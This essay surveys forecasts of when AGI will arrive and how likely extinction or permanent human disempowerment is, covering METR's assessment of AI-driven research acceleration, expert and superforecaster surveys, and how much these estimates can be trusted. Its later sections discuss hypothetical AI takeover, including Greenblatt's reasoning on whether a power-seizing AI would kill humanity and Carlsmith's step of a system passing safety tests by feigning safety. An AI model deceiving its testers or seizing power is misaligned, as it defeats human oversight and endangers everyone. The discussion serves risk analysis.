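Lifland initially forecast late dates for AGI, partly because he assumed that people drawn to AI safety were biased towards short timelines and adjusted for it. After AI did far better on mathematics and general knowledge tests in 2022 than he and other forecasters had predicted, he moved his median ten years earlier.

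Both men pushed their dates back during 2025. In January 2026, newspapers reported this as a retreat from a prediction that the world would end in 2027. The authors objected that they had never been confident of 2027, and that the newspapers had compared the most likely year in the old forecast with a median in the new one.

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace in their AI 2027 scenario. By August they had raised that estimate to 70–90%.

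In the same month the AI Futures Project added a simple method based on "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. The method assumes that the part of the uplift above 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo guessed that:

- the uplift was 2, so the part above 1 was 1;
- that part doubled every five months;
- a company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI once the uplift reached 20, so the part above 1 had to reach 19.

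Going from 1 to 19 takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives the spring of 2028. The starting value is the weakest part of this estimate. Anthropic's staff estimated their own uplift at 4 in an April survey, which would move the date up to mid-2027 at the latest if the other guesses stay the same. METR had measured an uplift of only 1.04 to 1.2 in an earlier study of developers, but thought the result was too low because people who relied heavily on AI were less willing to take part. Starting from an uplift of 1.2 gives the spring of 2029.

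### What changed in the autumn of 2026

In early November METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. It estimated that the company was making progress about twice as fast as before, with anything from 1.3 to 3 times being plausible, and that AI itself accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. The comparison period, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, was March 2024 to October 2025. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which build better ones again.)

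Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, gave much earlier dates. They calculated that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast, which put the real world five months ahead of "AI 2027". Less than three months before, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had put the chance of such a speedup by November below 4%. They all now think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027, meaning roughly AI so useful that a company would rather fire all its human researchers than have the world's best ones work without it. They see a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

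They used several methods to estimate a date from the new evidence, and most gave answers between February 2027 and mid-2028. The methods share much of their evidence, so their agreement is weaker support than it seems. All the forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development.

The evidence behind this revision is hard for outsiders to judge. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. Much of what METR saw was also open to more than one interpretation. So a large change in several well-known forecasts depends heavily on one estimate about one company, whose range includes a fairly modest speed-up. Still, METR probably had more access to evidence on this question than any previous outside evaluator, and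 its faster time horizons also support the revision.

AI's progress in mathematics persuaded other people. When FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard problems, added its hardest tier in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%. In September 2026, the technology outlet QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a revised version. Two months later, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a question about prime numbers open since 1859, was found with AI.

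The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had been one of the better-known advocates of longer timelines. Earlier in 2026, Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, published in November, Patel expects AI to match the best AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. The speed of progress in mathematics was a major reason for the change.

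These results show that AI can do more than rearrange what people have already worked out. They are weaker evidence that AI can do ordinary jobs. A computer can check a proof, so a model can attempt millions of them in training and learn from the ones that succeed. Nobody can train a model that way on hiring decisions or five-year research plans, because the results come late and people disagree about how good they are.

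METR tested models on some tasks that are hard to score. It asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues found that models were getting better at hard-to-score tasks too, and how quickly they keep improving probably matters more to the date of AGI than another doubling of the time horizon.

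### What other groups expect

The Summit's attendees expect AGI much earlier than most other groups asked about something similar. In October 2023, AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) collected answers from 2,778 AI researchers. Their combined answers gave a 50% chance that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2047, and a 50% chance that every occupation could be automated by 2116. An occupation is made up of tasks, so the two dates ought to be close, and the 69-year gap suggests that many researchers had no settled view. The survey is now mainly of historical interest, since its respondents had seen ChatGPT but none of the systems that can work alone for hours.

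The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make predictions more accurate, polled a panel in April and May 2026 and reported the results in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. Superforecasters are people with an excellent record of predicting world events, usually without special knowledge of the subject. In October, Anthropic's *The AI expectations gap* compared the company's staff with the American public.

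| Who, and when | Milestone | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Summit attendees, February 2026 | AI could automate over 90% of 2025 job roles, physical ones included | median 2033 |
| AI researchers, October 2023 | machines could do every task better and more cheaply | 50% by 2047 |
| AI researchers, October 2023 | machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply | 50% by 2116 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, spring 2026 | AI beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming this happens by 2100 | median 2050 |
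| Its superforecasters, spring 2026 | the same | median 2047 |
| Anthropic staff who responded, August 2026 | AI is capable of a Nobel-level discovery | 91% expect it by 2030 |
| US adults, August 2026 | the same | 39% expect it by 2030 |

The milestone put to the Institute's expert panel doesn't require robots, which makes it easier to reach than the Summit's. But it requires AI to beat excellent professionals in every occupation, while the Summit's definition lets a tenth of jobs remain, so a single difficult occupation could delay the panel's milestone by years. The panel's dates also assume that the milestone will be reached this century. A forecaster who gives that an 80% chance, and whose median date on this assumption is 2050, thinks there is a 40% chance of reaching it by 2050.

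The definitions probably don't explain all of the 17-year gap between the Summit's median and the experts'. People who expect AGI late have less reason to make a career of AI safety, so the Summit's respondents were likely to give early dates. Both groups answered before the autumn's results, and either might give an earlier date now.

In Anthropic's comparison, the staff and the public largely agreed about what AI could already do, so they disagree mainly about how fast it will improve. The 91% figure is not a forecast of AGI by 2030, because a great discovery is a much narrower milestone.

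Some people outside effective altruism and AI companies also expect AGI soon. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* found that most respondents expected "AGI-like systems" within a few years.

### The case for longer timelines

The researcher Ege Erdil defended longer timelines in a debate that Patel published on 27 November 2026, after METR's reports and most of the year's mathematical results. His median estimate for full automation is 2040. Erdil has argued for some time that forecasts like "AI 2027" overestimate how much AI can speed up research by thinking, because research also needs experiments, which require chips.

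Suppose half the time in a research project goes on thinking and writing code, and half on waiting for experiments to run. If AI does the first half instantly, the project takes half as long, so progress only doubles. To make progress ten times as fast, AI would have to cut nine-tenths of the time, including most of the waiting. It might cut the waiting by choosing better experiments or running smaller ones, and people who expect an explosion of progress think it will.

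METR's estimate for Anthropic is directly relevant to this argument but doesn't settle it. It covers overall progress, so it includes time spent waiting for chips. A doubling could be an early point on a steep curve or close to the ceiling in the example above. According to Mowshowitz's summary, METR observed no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would stop further acceleration, which is evidence against the ceiling. But a bottleneck of this kind might not show until it slowed the faster parts of the work.

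Some people who expect AGI early have given other reasons it might take longer. In August, Lifland added time to his model's forecast to allow for a possible shortage of good training data and for mistakes he might not have noticed. He had also allowed for unnoticed mistakes in 2025 and was glad he had. Brendan Halstead, who also worked on the model, suggested that AI systems' technical skill might keep improving while progress stalled on making them reliable and honest enough to be worth using.

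Some forecasts of short timelines have already proved wrong, and others will soon be tested. Anthropic forecast that "powerful AI", its term for systems that match or exceed Nobel prizewinners across most fields, would arrive by late 2026 or early 2027. *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation that takes short timelines seriously, put the chance at around 6%.

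Erdil's median was 2040, but in the same debate he gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. The median Summit respondent gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2030, using a different definition.

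## How likely do they think extinction or disempowerment is?

The Summit attendees who gave their AGI dates in February 2026 also answered this question: "What is the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100?" The median answer was 25% and the mean was 34%. The middle half of the 59 answers ran from 14% to 50%, and the full range was 5% to 95%.

The most common answers were between 20% and 29%, but a second cluster gave 50% or more, including nine people who gave at least 70%. Those nine raise the mean considerably, and without them it would be no higher than about 28%. Most respondents think humanity will probably keep control of its future, though a sizeable minority think it probably won't.

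People who expected AGI sooner tended to give higher risk estimates, but the link was weak, with a correlation of −0.25. Differences in expected dates account for only about 6% of the variation in risk estimates. Among 59 people, a correlation that size would turn up about one time in twenty if there were no link.

The question did not mention AI, so the 25% covers every cause. One respondent thought full extinction would be fairly hard to cause, and put most of their probability on effects of new technology such as a nuclear war after civilisation collapses. AI was presumably the main worry for most people at a meeting like this, but they were not asked to estimate its risk separately.

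Respondents also defined disempowerment differently. One would not count a future in which considered human preferences still had a major influence, even if humans as they exist today were gone. Another counted only futures where few or no human values survive, and excluded a deliberate handover to a successor species that shares many of those values. A third put extinction below 10% and saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, but thought such a future might not be bad. Someone else asked how much control most people have over their time even now. It was also unclear from the question whether a dictator who used AI to rule forever would count, since a few humans would still be in charge.

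### From AI takeover to extinction

Estimates like these reached a mass audience in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher formerly at OpenAI, posted about resigning. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) described an online panic as people discovered that AI researchers put the odds of catastrophe at 10%, 20% or sometimes far higher. Some of the people who give these figures mean the chance that everyone dies, but others include the collapse of civilisation, as Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) pointed out. Many readers will have taken the figures to mean only extinction.

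An exchange about the Summit results shows how much this matters. A reader asked Buck Shlegeris, who heads Redwood Research, for his probability of human extinction in the next ten years. Shlegeris replied with his probability of an AI takeover in that time, about 35%, and said he mostly agreed with his colleague Ryan Greenblatt about what would happen to people afterwards. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Greenblatt guesses that a takeover would lead to extinction about 25% of the time. Multiplying the two gives:

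35% chance of takeover × 25% chance of extinction if it happens ≈ 9% chance of extinction

Shlegeris could truthfully answer 35% if asked about disempowerment and 9% if asked about extinction. The difference of 26 percentage points is the probability he gives to takeovers that some people survive.

The 9% is the chance that a takeover happens within ten years and eventually causes extinction. Greenblatt counts an extinction if the takeover causes it at any time in the following 300 years. He also guesses that a takeover would kill about half of the people now alive, on average. The two men's figures imply that a person alive today has about a 17.5% chance of being killed by a takeover.

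Greenblatt reached his 25% by asking why an AI that had seized effectively all power would kill people or spare them. If it had no reason to keep them alive, he expects they would all die, probably as a by-product of very fast industrial growth that boiled the oceans or took the Earth apart for materials. But he thinks sparing them would probably delay the AI's expansion by less than a month and use well under a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach, so even a very slight preference for keeping people alive could be enough for it to spare them.

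He gives about an 85% chance that the AI would have at least this slight wish, either because it cared a little itself or because others it traded with did. He takes the possibility of trade with aliens seriously. Even with this wish, the AI might not save anyone if, for example, several AI systems were racing each other and none could risk the delay. After allowing for such cases, he puts the chance of extinction from industrial growth at about 15%. He adds around 5% for killing during the takeover itself, since a weaker AI might need to kill people to win, and around 4% for an AI that wants people dead or changed beyond recognition.

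A commenter on the notes shared many of Greenblatt's intuitions but put the chance that an AI would care even a little at no more than 10–15%. If the commenter is right, nearly every takeover would end in extinction, and a 35% chance of takeover would mean roughly a 30% chance that everyone dies. The difference between 9% and 30% comes entirely from a guess about a future AI's motives.

Greenblatt doesn't think this disagreement should change what most people in the field do, since preventing a takeover prevents both outcomes. He also stresses that people who survived a takeover would have lost control of the future, which would probably be much worse as a result. The distinction matters more to donors who count only the lives of people alive today.

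### Ord's one in ten

In *The Precipice*, Toby Ord put the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at one in ten. His estimate for all causes was about one in six (AlterNet, *Why this philosopher fears we have a 1 in 6 chance*, 2020), so AI made up more than half of the total. The AI estimate covers more than extinction, because an existential catastrophe need not kill everyone.

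Ord assumed that people would notice the dangers and take significant steps against them. He thought the total risk would be about twice as high if they carried on as usual. He also asked readers not to take the figures as precise, since he meant them "to show the right order of magnitude", in a passage quoted in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*. Read that way, one in ten is compatible with anything from about 3% to 30%, which includes most of the medians that AI safety researchers have given since.

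### Carlsmith's six steps

Ord's estimate was a single judgement. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher then working at Open Philanthropy, broke the question into steps so that readers could see where they disagreed. He considered AI systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as science, hacking or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and they understand what they could gain by having power over people. He gave each step a probability, assuming all the earlier ones had happened.

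| By 2070 | Probability, given the earlier steps | All steps so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Building such systems is possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that would never seek power against their makers' wishes are much harder to build than ones that would, but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some systems in use seek power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
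| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The first figure was his own forecast of AI progress, based partly on research at Open Philanthropy. His main doubt about the second step was that companies might do the same work with collections of specialised programs, which resembles what Karnofsky had hoped for from "tools" in 2012.

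Carlsmith found the third step the hardest to judge. He expected a perfectly safe system to be very difficult to build, especially when developers select for good behaviour without controlling or understanding the system's goals. But a system need only behave well in the situations it meets, and ordinary testing should expose many systems that don't. A system could pass the tests by pretending to be safer than it was. He thought this possible but only under fairly specific conditions, since the system would have to care about being put into use and its makers would have to miss the deception. Developers might also use a system they had doubts about because it was profitable or a rival was about to do the same.

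For the fourth step, he expected smaller accidents to give some warning, and companies and governments have good reasons to avoid a trillion-dollar mistake. He still thought such a mistake was more likely than not, because the least careful developers might go ahead anyway and press the others to follow. The fifth step is a big jump, from a trillion dollars of damage to all of humanity permanently losing control. A trillion dollars is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, and the world might organize an effective response after damage on that scale.

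He admitted that he had not thought much about the sixth step, which some of the Summit's respondents would dispute because they can imagine a disempowered humanity with a decent future. None of the six steps is about how many people die.

Multiplying the probabilities of many steps can make the final estimate too low. A cautious person who never goes above 90% on any step cannot get above 53% for all six, however strong the evidence. Carlsmith knew of this problem and tried rewording the argument with fewer steps. A catastrophe could also happen without all six being true, for example if someone built a dangerous system out of curiosity rather than for profit. He would have added a percentage point or two for such cases.

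In May 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10%, without publishing new figures for each step. Expecting advanced AI sooner can explain only part of the increase, because the product would rise only to about 8% even if the first step were certain. He had probably also become more pessimistic about at least one other step. The third and fifth steps, both at 40%, could increase the result most, since raising either one to 80% would double it.

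By November 2025 Carlsmith was leaving Open Philanthropy to help design the character of Anthropic's Claude models. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) gave a "double-digit" probability that the technology companies like Anthropic are building will destroy humanity's entire future. He didn't say by when, so it is hard to tell whether his estimate had risen since 2022. He also wrote that neither Anthropic nor anyone else had an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely, and that working out the most promising plan he knew of had made him more pessimistic.

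### Two early surveys of the field

For *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021), Clarke, Carlier and Schuett wrote to 135 AI safety and governance researchers in August 2020 and got 75 replies. The median respondent gave a 10% chance of an existential catastrophe due to AI at any time, and 5% within fifty years. The means were 23% and 12%. The question covered misuse and bad governance as well as AI systems escaping control.

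Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, got higher answers the following May. Bensinger (2021), in *"Existential risk from AI" survey results*, reports that he contacted about 117 people who worked on long-term AI risk and that 44 replied. He asked how likely it was that the future would be drastically less valuable than it could have been, for either of two reasons:

- humanity did not do enough technical AI safety research (median 20%, mean about 30%);
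- AI systems did not do what the people deploying them wanted or intended (median 30%, mean about 40%).

Individual answers varied widely. One person answered about 2% to both questions, and another answered 98% and 96%. On the second question, the median was 70% among respondents from MIRI and 26% among those from OpenAI, though only five people said they worked at MIRI.

The results also surprised Bensinger, who had predicted that at least 80% of researchers at five leading organisations would give a probability above 10% to a claim similar to the one in his first question. Of the 19 who replied from those organisations, 11 (58%) did.

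A future can be "drastically less" valuable than it might have been even if nobody dies. One respondent, who answered 20% to both questions, complained that the wording could cover a future far better than the present but still far short of the best possible one. That person had tried to choose a figure between the broad and narrow readings, and would have given a lower one for the destruction of the world alone. Another answered 50% to the second question but thought the figure would be about 15% on the most plausible narrow reading. It would therefore be a serious mistake to quote Bensinger's 30% as a chance of extinction, and even "disempowerment" is narrower than what he asked about.

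### AI researchers and superforecasters

Most people who publish AI research do not work on safety, and they give lower estimates. In the October 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) randomly gave each participant one of three questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5% for the question about future AI advances in general, with no time limit. Kestin and Soares give the mean as 16.2%, so a minority must have answered far above the median. The median was also 5% for the version limited to the next hundred years, and 10% for the version about people failing to control advanced AI.

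The lowest answer among the 59 Summit attendees was 5%, the same figure the typical AI researcher gave, though the questions differed.

Between 41% and 51% of the AI researchers surveyed, depending on the version of the question, gave extinction or disempowerment at least a 10% chance, so the 5% figure doesn't mean that they dismiss the danger. In another part of the survey, 68% thought that machines able to outperform humans at every task were more likely to turn out well than badly, but nearly half of them still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome such as extinction.

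People still use the 2023 answers as a benchmark. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (November 2026) compared them with the answers of 241 AI models to the same question. The models learned from human writing, so their 10% is hardly an independent estimate.

Superforecasters gave far lower figures than experts did. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 superforecasters and experts made forecasts and tried to persuade each other. The tournament defined extinction as fewer than 5,000 people surviving, as its organisers explained on the EA Forum. The median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100. The median was 3% among AI experts and 4.75% among experts on existential risk in general.

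Experts and superforecasters were closer on the total risk from all causes. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the median expert gave a 6% chance of extinction by 2100 and a 20% chance of a catastrophe that killed more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The superforecasters gave 1% and 9%. They disagreed more about AI than about any other single risk, and few people in either group changed their estimates much, even though the tournament rewarded persuasion.

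A follow-up, reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, brought together 22 people chosen because they disagreed about AI. The concerned group gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and the sceptics gave 0.12%. A catastrophe meant extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with fewer than a million people alive or a world economy below $1 trillion a year. An AI takeover that left two million people living comfortably beside a booming machine economy would not count. Some of the people most worried about AI expect roughly that outcome, so the question leaves out much of the risk they see.

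The Forecasting Research Institute's newest forecasts, published in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, come from a panel it polled in May and June 2026. It asked how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe by 2100 that kills more than 10% of the people alive within five years. The median expert put the chance at 2% if AI is still only a capable assistant by 2030, and at 10% if AI can by then match or beat the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. Such a catastrophe would kill over 800 million people, more than any disaster in history, but it would still fall far short of extinction, so these experts' extinction estimates must be lower.

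| Group | Date | Outcome and deadline | Median | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety and governance researchers (Clarke and colleagues) | August 2020 | existential catastrophe due to AI, no deadline | 10% | mean 23% |
| Long-term AI risk researchers (Bensinger) | May 2021 | future drastically less valuable because AI does not do what its deployers intended, no deadline | 30% | individual answers from 2% to 96% |
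| Superforecasters in the tournament | 2022 | extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 0.38% | 0.10–0.75%* |
| AI experts in the tournament | 2022 | the same | 3% | 0.49–10%* |
| Existential risk experts in the tournament | 2022 | the same | 4.75% | 1.9–14%* |
| AI researchers | October 2023 | extinction or similarly severe disempowerment from AI, no deadline | 5% | mean 16.2%; 47% gave at least 10% |
| Summit attendees | February 2026 | extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause before 2100 | 25% | middle half 14–50% |
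| Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel | May–June 2026 | AI catastrophe killing over 10% of people within five years, by 2100 | 2% if progress is slow, 10% if rapid | – |

\* A 95% confidence interval for the group's median. Individual answers varied more widely.

The Summit's median is about 66 times the superforecasters', but the two groups were forecasting different outcomes. If the Summit's 25% referred entirely to AI takeover, and a quarter of takeovers led to extinction, as Greenblatt guesses, the Summit's figure for extinction would be about 6%. That is close to the 4.75% that existential risk experts gave in the tournament, but still about 16 times the superforecasters' figure. This conversion is crude, since some attendees had other causes in mind and many would reject Greenblatt's guess. It suggests, however, that much of the apparent gap between the Summit and other specialists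 comes from counting disempowerment along with extinction, and that a large gap with the superforecasters would remain without it.

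## How far can these estimates be trusted?

The AI safety leaders' and the superforecasters' estimates of extinction risk differ about sixteenfold, even after allowing for the different questions they answered, so the two groups cannot both be right. Nobody can wait until 2100 to see who was closer, but readers can examine how each group arrived at its numbers and how well the tournament's forecasters did on questions that now have answers.

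### Who answers the surveys

People who think AI is dangerous are more likely to make a career of AI safety, so a survey of the field's leaders would find a lot of worry even if the risk were small. For example, in a group of 1,000 people who have thought about the subject, 800 might put the risk at 2% and 200 at 30%. If half of the worried people but only one in forty of the others went into AI safety, the field would consist of 100 people who say 30% and 20 who say 2%. Even if everyone answered honestly, the median estimate would be 30% in the field and 2% in the original group.

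The 2026 Summit survey had further filters, since the organisers chose the guests and published answers only from the 59 who consented. One critic wrote that the guests were "heavily selected" for agreement with the views common in effective altruism, at Constellation and at Trajan House, an Oxford office building used by the movement. The critic guessed that this cluster accounts for perhaps 30% of thinking about existential risk and AI safety. Before the event, guests also received memos by some of the cluster's most prominent members. The critic objected that the organisers then polled these guests and presented the results as the views of the field's leaders.

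The organisers accepted that they had selected for such views, which they thought fair for an event about existential risk. They also agreed that some guests had read the memos before answering. But they had soon begun ranking the memos by guests' votes, and some of those they had first recommended did poorly. They thought many guests had probably answered before reading much, though they lacked full data. The disputed memos argued for more work on AI-enabled human takeovers, so they are more likely to have influenced guests' answers about priorities than their estimates of the probability of extinction or disempowerment.

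A second critic listed five groups that care about existential risk but do not fit the Summit's main cluster:

- MIRI and the people close to it;
- Pause AI, which campaigns for a halt to development;
- academic researchers in machine learning;
- people who study how many AI systems and human institutions affect each other;
- people around Anthropic, who tend to be more favourable to racing ahead.

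A guest replied that about two and a half of the five had been "decently" represented. The second critic cared more about whether the organisers had invited each group's strongest opponents of the consensus, such as Eliezer Yudkowsky, and expected the Summit to do neither very well nor very badly on that test.

Inviting more of these people might not have changed the median much, because MIRI's staff would probably have raised it and academic researchers would probably have lowered it. One group can also affect a median less than its reputation suggests. In Bensinger's 2021 survey, leaving out MIRI's staff and everyone who named no employer lowers the median answer to the second question only from 30% to 26%.

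The tournament also had selection problems. About 42% of its experts had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of its superforecasters. Dropout rates were 51% for experts and 19% for superforecasters. One reader suspected that experts willing to spend months debating extinction risk with strangers are unusually open to strange ideas.

Social pressure can also lower the estimates. One researcher recalled feeling uneasy about answering 65% in the 2020 survey when respected effective altruists might say 10%. He gave his real figure because he believed the survey was anonymous, but someone speaking under their own name might give a lower one.

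People who worry about AI are more likely to go into AI safety, which is a reason to put little weight on how many of the field's leaders are worried and to look at their arguments instead. This selection does not show that they are wrong. Vaccine researchers mostly believe in vaccines, and they also know more about them than other people do.

### Shared sources and deference

Fifty-nine opinions would be strong evidence if 59 people had reached them separately. But people in AI safety read the same reports and talk to each other, so when one of them is wrong, others are probably wrong in the same direction. Statisticians have a formula for this, which they also use when they survey pupils from the same school. If n people give estimates, and any two people's errors have a correlation of r, the group carries as much information as this many independent people:

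n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

The formula gives the number of people with independent errors whose average would be as reliable as the group's. Independent errors partly cancel, so if each person's error has variance σ², the error of an average of n people has variance σ²/n. Shared error does not cancel, which raises the variance to σ²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n.

With a correlation of 0.2, the Summit's 59 respondents provide about as much information as five independent people would. The effective sample size is 59 / (1 + 58 × 0.2) = 59 / 12.6, or about 4.7.

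| Correlation between errors | Independent people that 59 respondents are worth |
|---|---|
| 0 | 59 |
| 0.05 | 15 |
| 0.2 | 4.7 |
| 0.5 | 2 |

A bigger survey would hardly make these estimates more reliable. If the correlation between respondents, r, is 0.2, even a thousand respondents provide only about as much information as five independent ones, because the effective sample size can never exceed 1/r.

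The Summit answers had a standard deviation of 24 points. If the errors were independent, the mean would typically be about 3 points away from the right answer. If they had a correlation of 0.2, it would typically be more than 12 points away. Nobody has measured the correlation for the Summit, and 0.2 is only an illustration. The wide range of answers does not show that the correlation is low, because a 15-point overestimate shared by everyone would not change the spread.

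Deference is one way errors spread. The pseudonymous blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, imagines a prominent thinker who guesses that a new danger has a 5% chance of ending humanity. A few others read the guess and settle on something close to it. Newcomers see that many clever people say about 5% and adopt it as the moderate position. If the first guess had been 0.1%, they might have adopted that instead.

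Some evidence suggests that people in this debate pay attention to each other's views. In the follow-up to the tournament, one of the most informative questions for both sides was whether their own peers would change their minds by 2030. The researchers thought this was more likely to reflect trust in those peers' reasoning than a wish to conform. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that strong proponents of AI risk overestimated how high other people's long-range forecasts were. Someone who defers to a consensus but overestimates it will give a forecast that is higher than the actual consensus.

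Deferring can be sensible for an individual. A biologist with no time to study AI may do better by adopting an informed friend's estimate than by inventing one. But it becomes a problem when a survey counts the biologist and the friend as two opinions. A reader of Bensinger's results suggested asking people for two numbers, one based only on their own reasoning and one that also considers what others think. The first would be more useful for counting opinions, and the difference between the two would show how much people defer.

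The same problem affects the sceptics. Many superforecasters assume that the world usually changes slowly, and if that is wrong about AI, their forecasts will share the error. Combining forecasts still helps when forecasters make different mistakes. On the tournament's short-term questions, the median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts.

### How wording changes the answer

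Alongside the tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 912 college graduates from the general public. It first asked them for the chance of extinction by 2100 as a percentage. In a follow-up survey of the same sample, it asked for the chance as "1-in-X", after showing them ten examples of probabilities, including a coin landing on tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and a newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million).

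| Outcome by 2100 | Median as a percentage | Median as odds | Percentage answer ÷ odds answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

The follow-up changed the format and added the examples at the same time, so it can't show how much each contributed. Both could act as anchors, pulling people's guesses towards particular numbers. Odds remind people of lotteries, and several of the examples were extremely unlikely events. Percentages may pull the other way, since people mostly see them between 1 and 100. A reader suggested showing some people the rare examples as percentages and others more ordinary examples as odds, which would help to separate the two effects.

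The lower answers aren't obviously better. A common estimate puts the chance that an asteroid ends humanity this century at around 1 in a million, so 1 in 15 million for all causes combined is hard to believe. As titotal points out, at least one set of answers must be wrong by several orders of magnitude, and both may be.

Giving percentages can also lead people to mistake ignorance for a moderate probability, though someone can be unsure about an event and still be confident that it won't happen. In titotal's example, a man who knows nothing about supervolcanoes thinks it would be overconfident to be 99% sure that Yellowstone won't have a giant eruption in the next 50 years, so he says 5%. The scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000, so his answer is about 700 times too high.

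It is unclear how far this applies to specialists. A member of the Institute's staff was surprised by the size of the effect but expected it to be smaller in the tournament, because most of the experts had already thought about the risks and superforecasters are used to handling probabilities. That is plausible, but the survey tested only the public. If the format lowered experts' estimates by even a factor of 100, the AI experts' median of 3% would become 0.03%.

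Smaller choices in survey design may also affect the estimates. Clarke and colleagues' 2020 survey offered a list of probabilities, with fourteen options below 10% and only two above 90%, whereas Bensinger let people write any number. The many low options may have led respondents to think low answers were normal. This could partly explain why Clarke's median was much lower than Bensinger's, though the surveys also had different respondents and questions.

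Even clear survey answers can be misreported. The Institute's expert panel predicted what share of its members would later say that AI progress by 2030 had been slow, moderate or rapid. The Institute reported the average answer for rapid progress, 23%, as a 23% chance of rapid progress. But these answers don't show how likely the panelists thought each scenario was, because someone who is 51% sure that 30% of the panel will choose a scenario would give the same answer, 30%, as someone who is 99% sure. The Institute corrected the wording after critics pointed this out in late 2025.

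### Months of debate and little agreement

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, warned that forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk, because feedback on accuracy comes slowly and good substitutes for it are hard to find. To try to make up for this, the tournament later that year paid people for persuasive arguments and for predicting what other participants would say.

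Four months of discussion changed few minds. Karger and colleagues think this would be puzzling if participants had been weighing evidence carefully, but less so if they were looking for evidence that confirmed their existing beliefs, with little fear of being proved wrong soon. In support of the second explanation, they found that the strongest proponents of AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years.

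Participants gave more practical explanations. By the time experts and superforecasters met, they had been working for months, and nobody had to post on the forum. One said that feedback often took more than a week, and by then he had forgotten his own reasoning. Another had wanted to set up calls because written comments seemed a poor way to settle such complicated questions.

The Institute's follow-up gave participants eight weeks and included video calls. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on it and the typical concerned participant 31. By the end, each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding is unlikely to explain much of the disagreement. The project's summary on the EA Forum gives these medians:

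| Question | Concerned group | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 25% | 0.10% |
| The same, at the end | 20% | 0.12% |
| AI better than humans in over 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100 | 88% | 90% |
| Very bad outcomes from AI within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |
| Year when AI displaces humans as the main force deciding the future | 2045 | 2450 |

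Debate explains little of even the small change in the first two rows. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said that politicians and the public had started paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

The groups agreed that very capable AI would probably arrive this century, and their estimates of serious harm over a thousand years were fairly close. They disagreed about how soon AI would far surpass people, how often it would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone and how well society would respond. The concerned group compared AI's arrival to the arrival of humans on most continents and what happened to large mammals there, and trusted long theoretical arguments more than the sceptics did.

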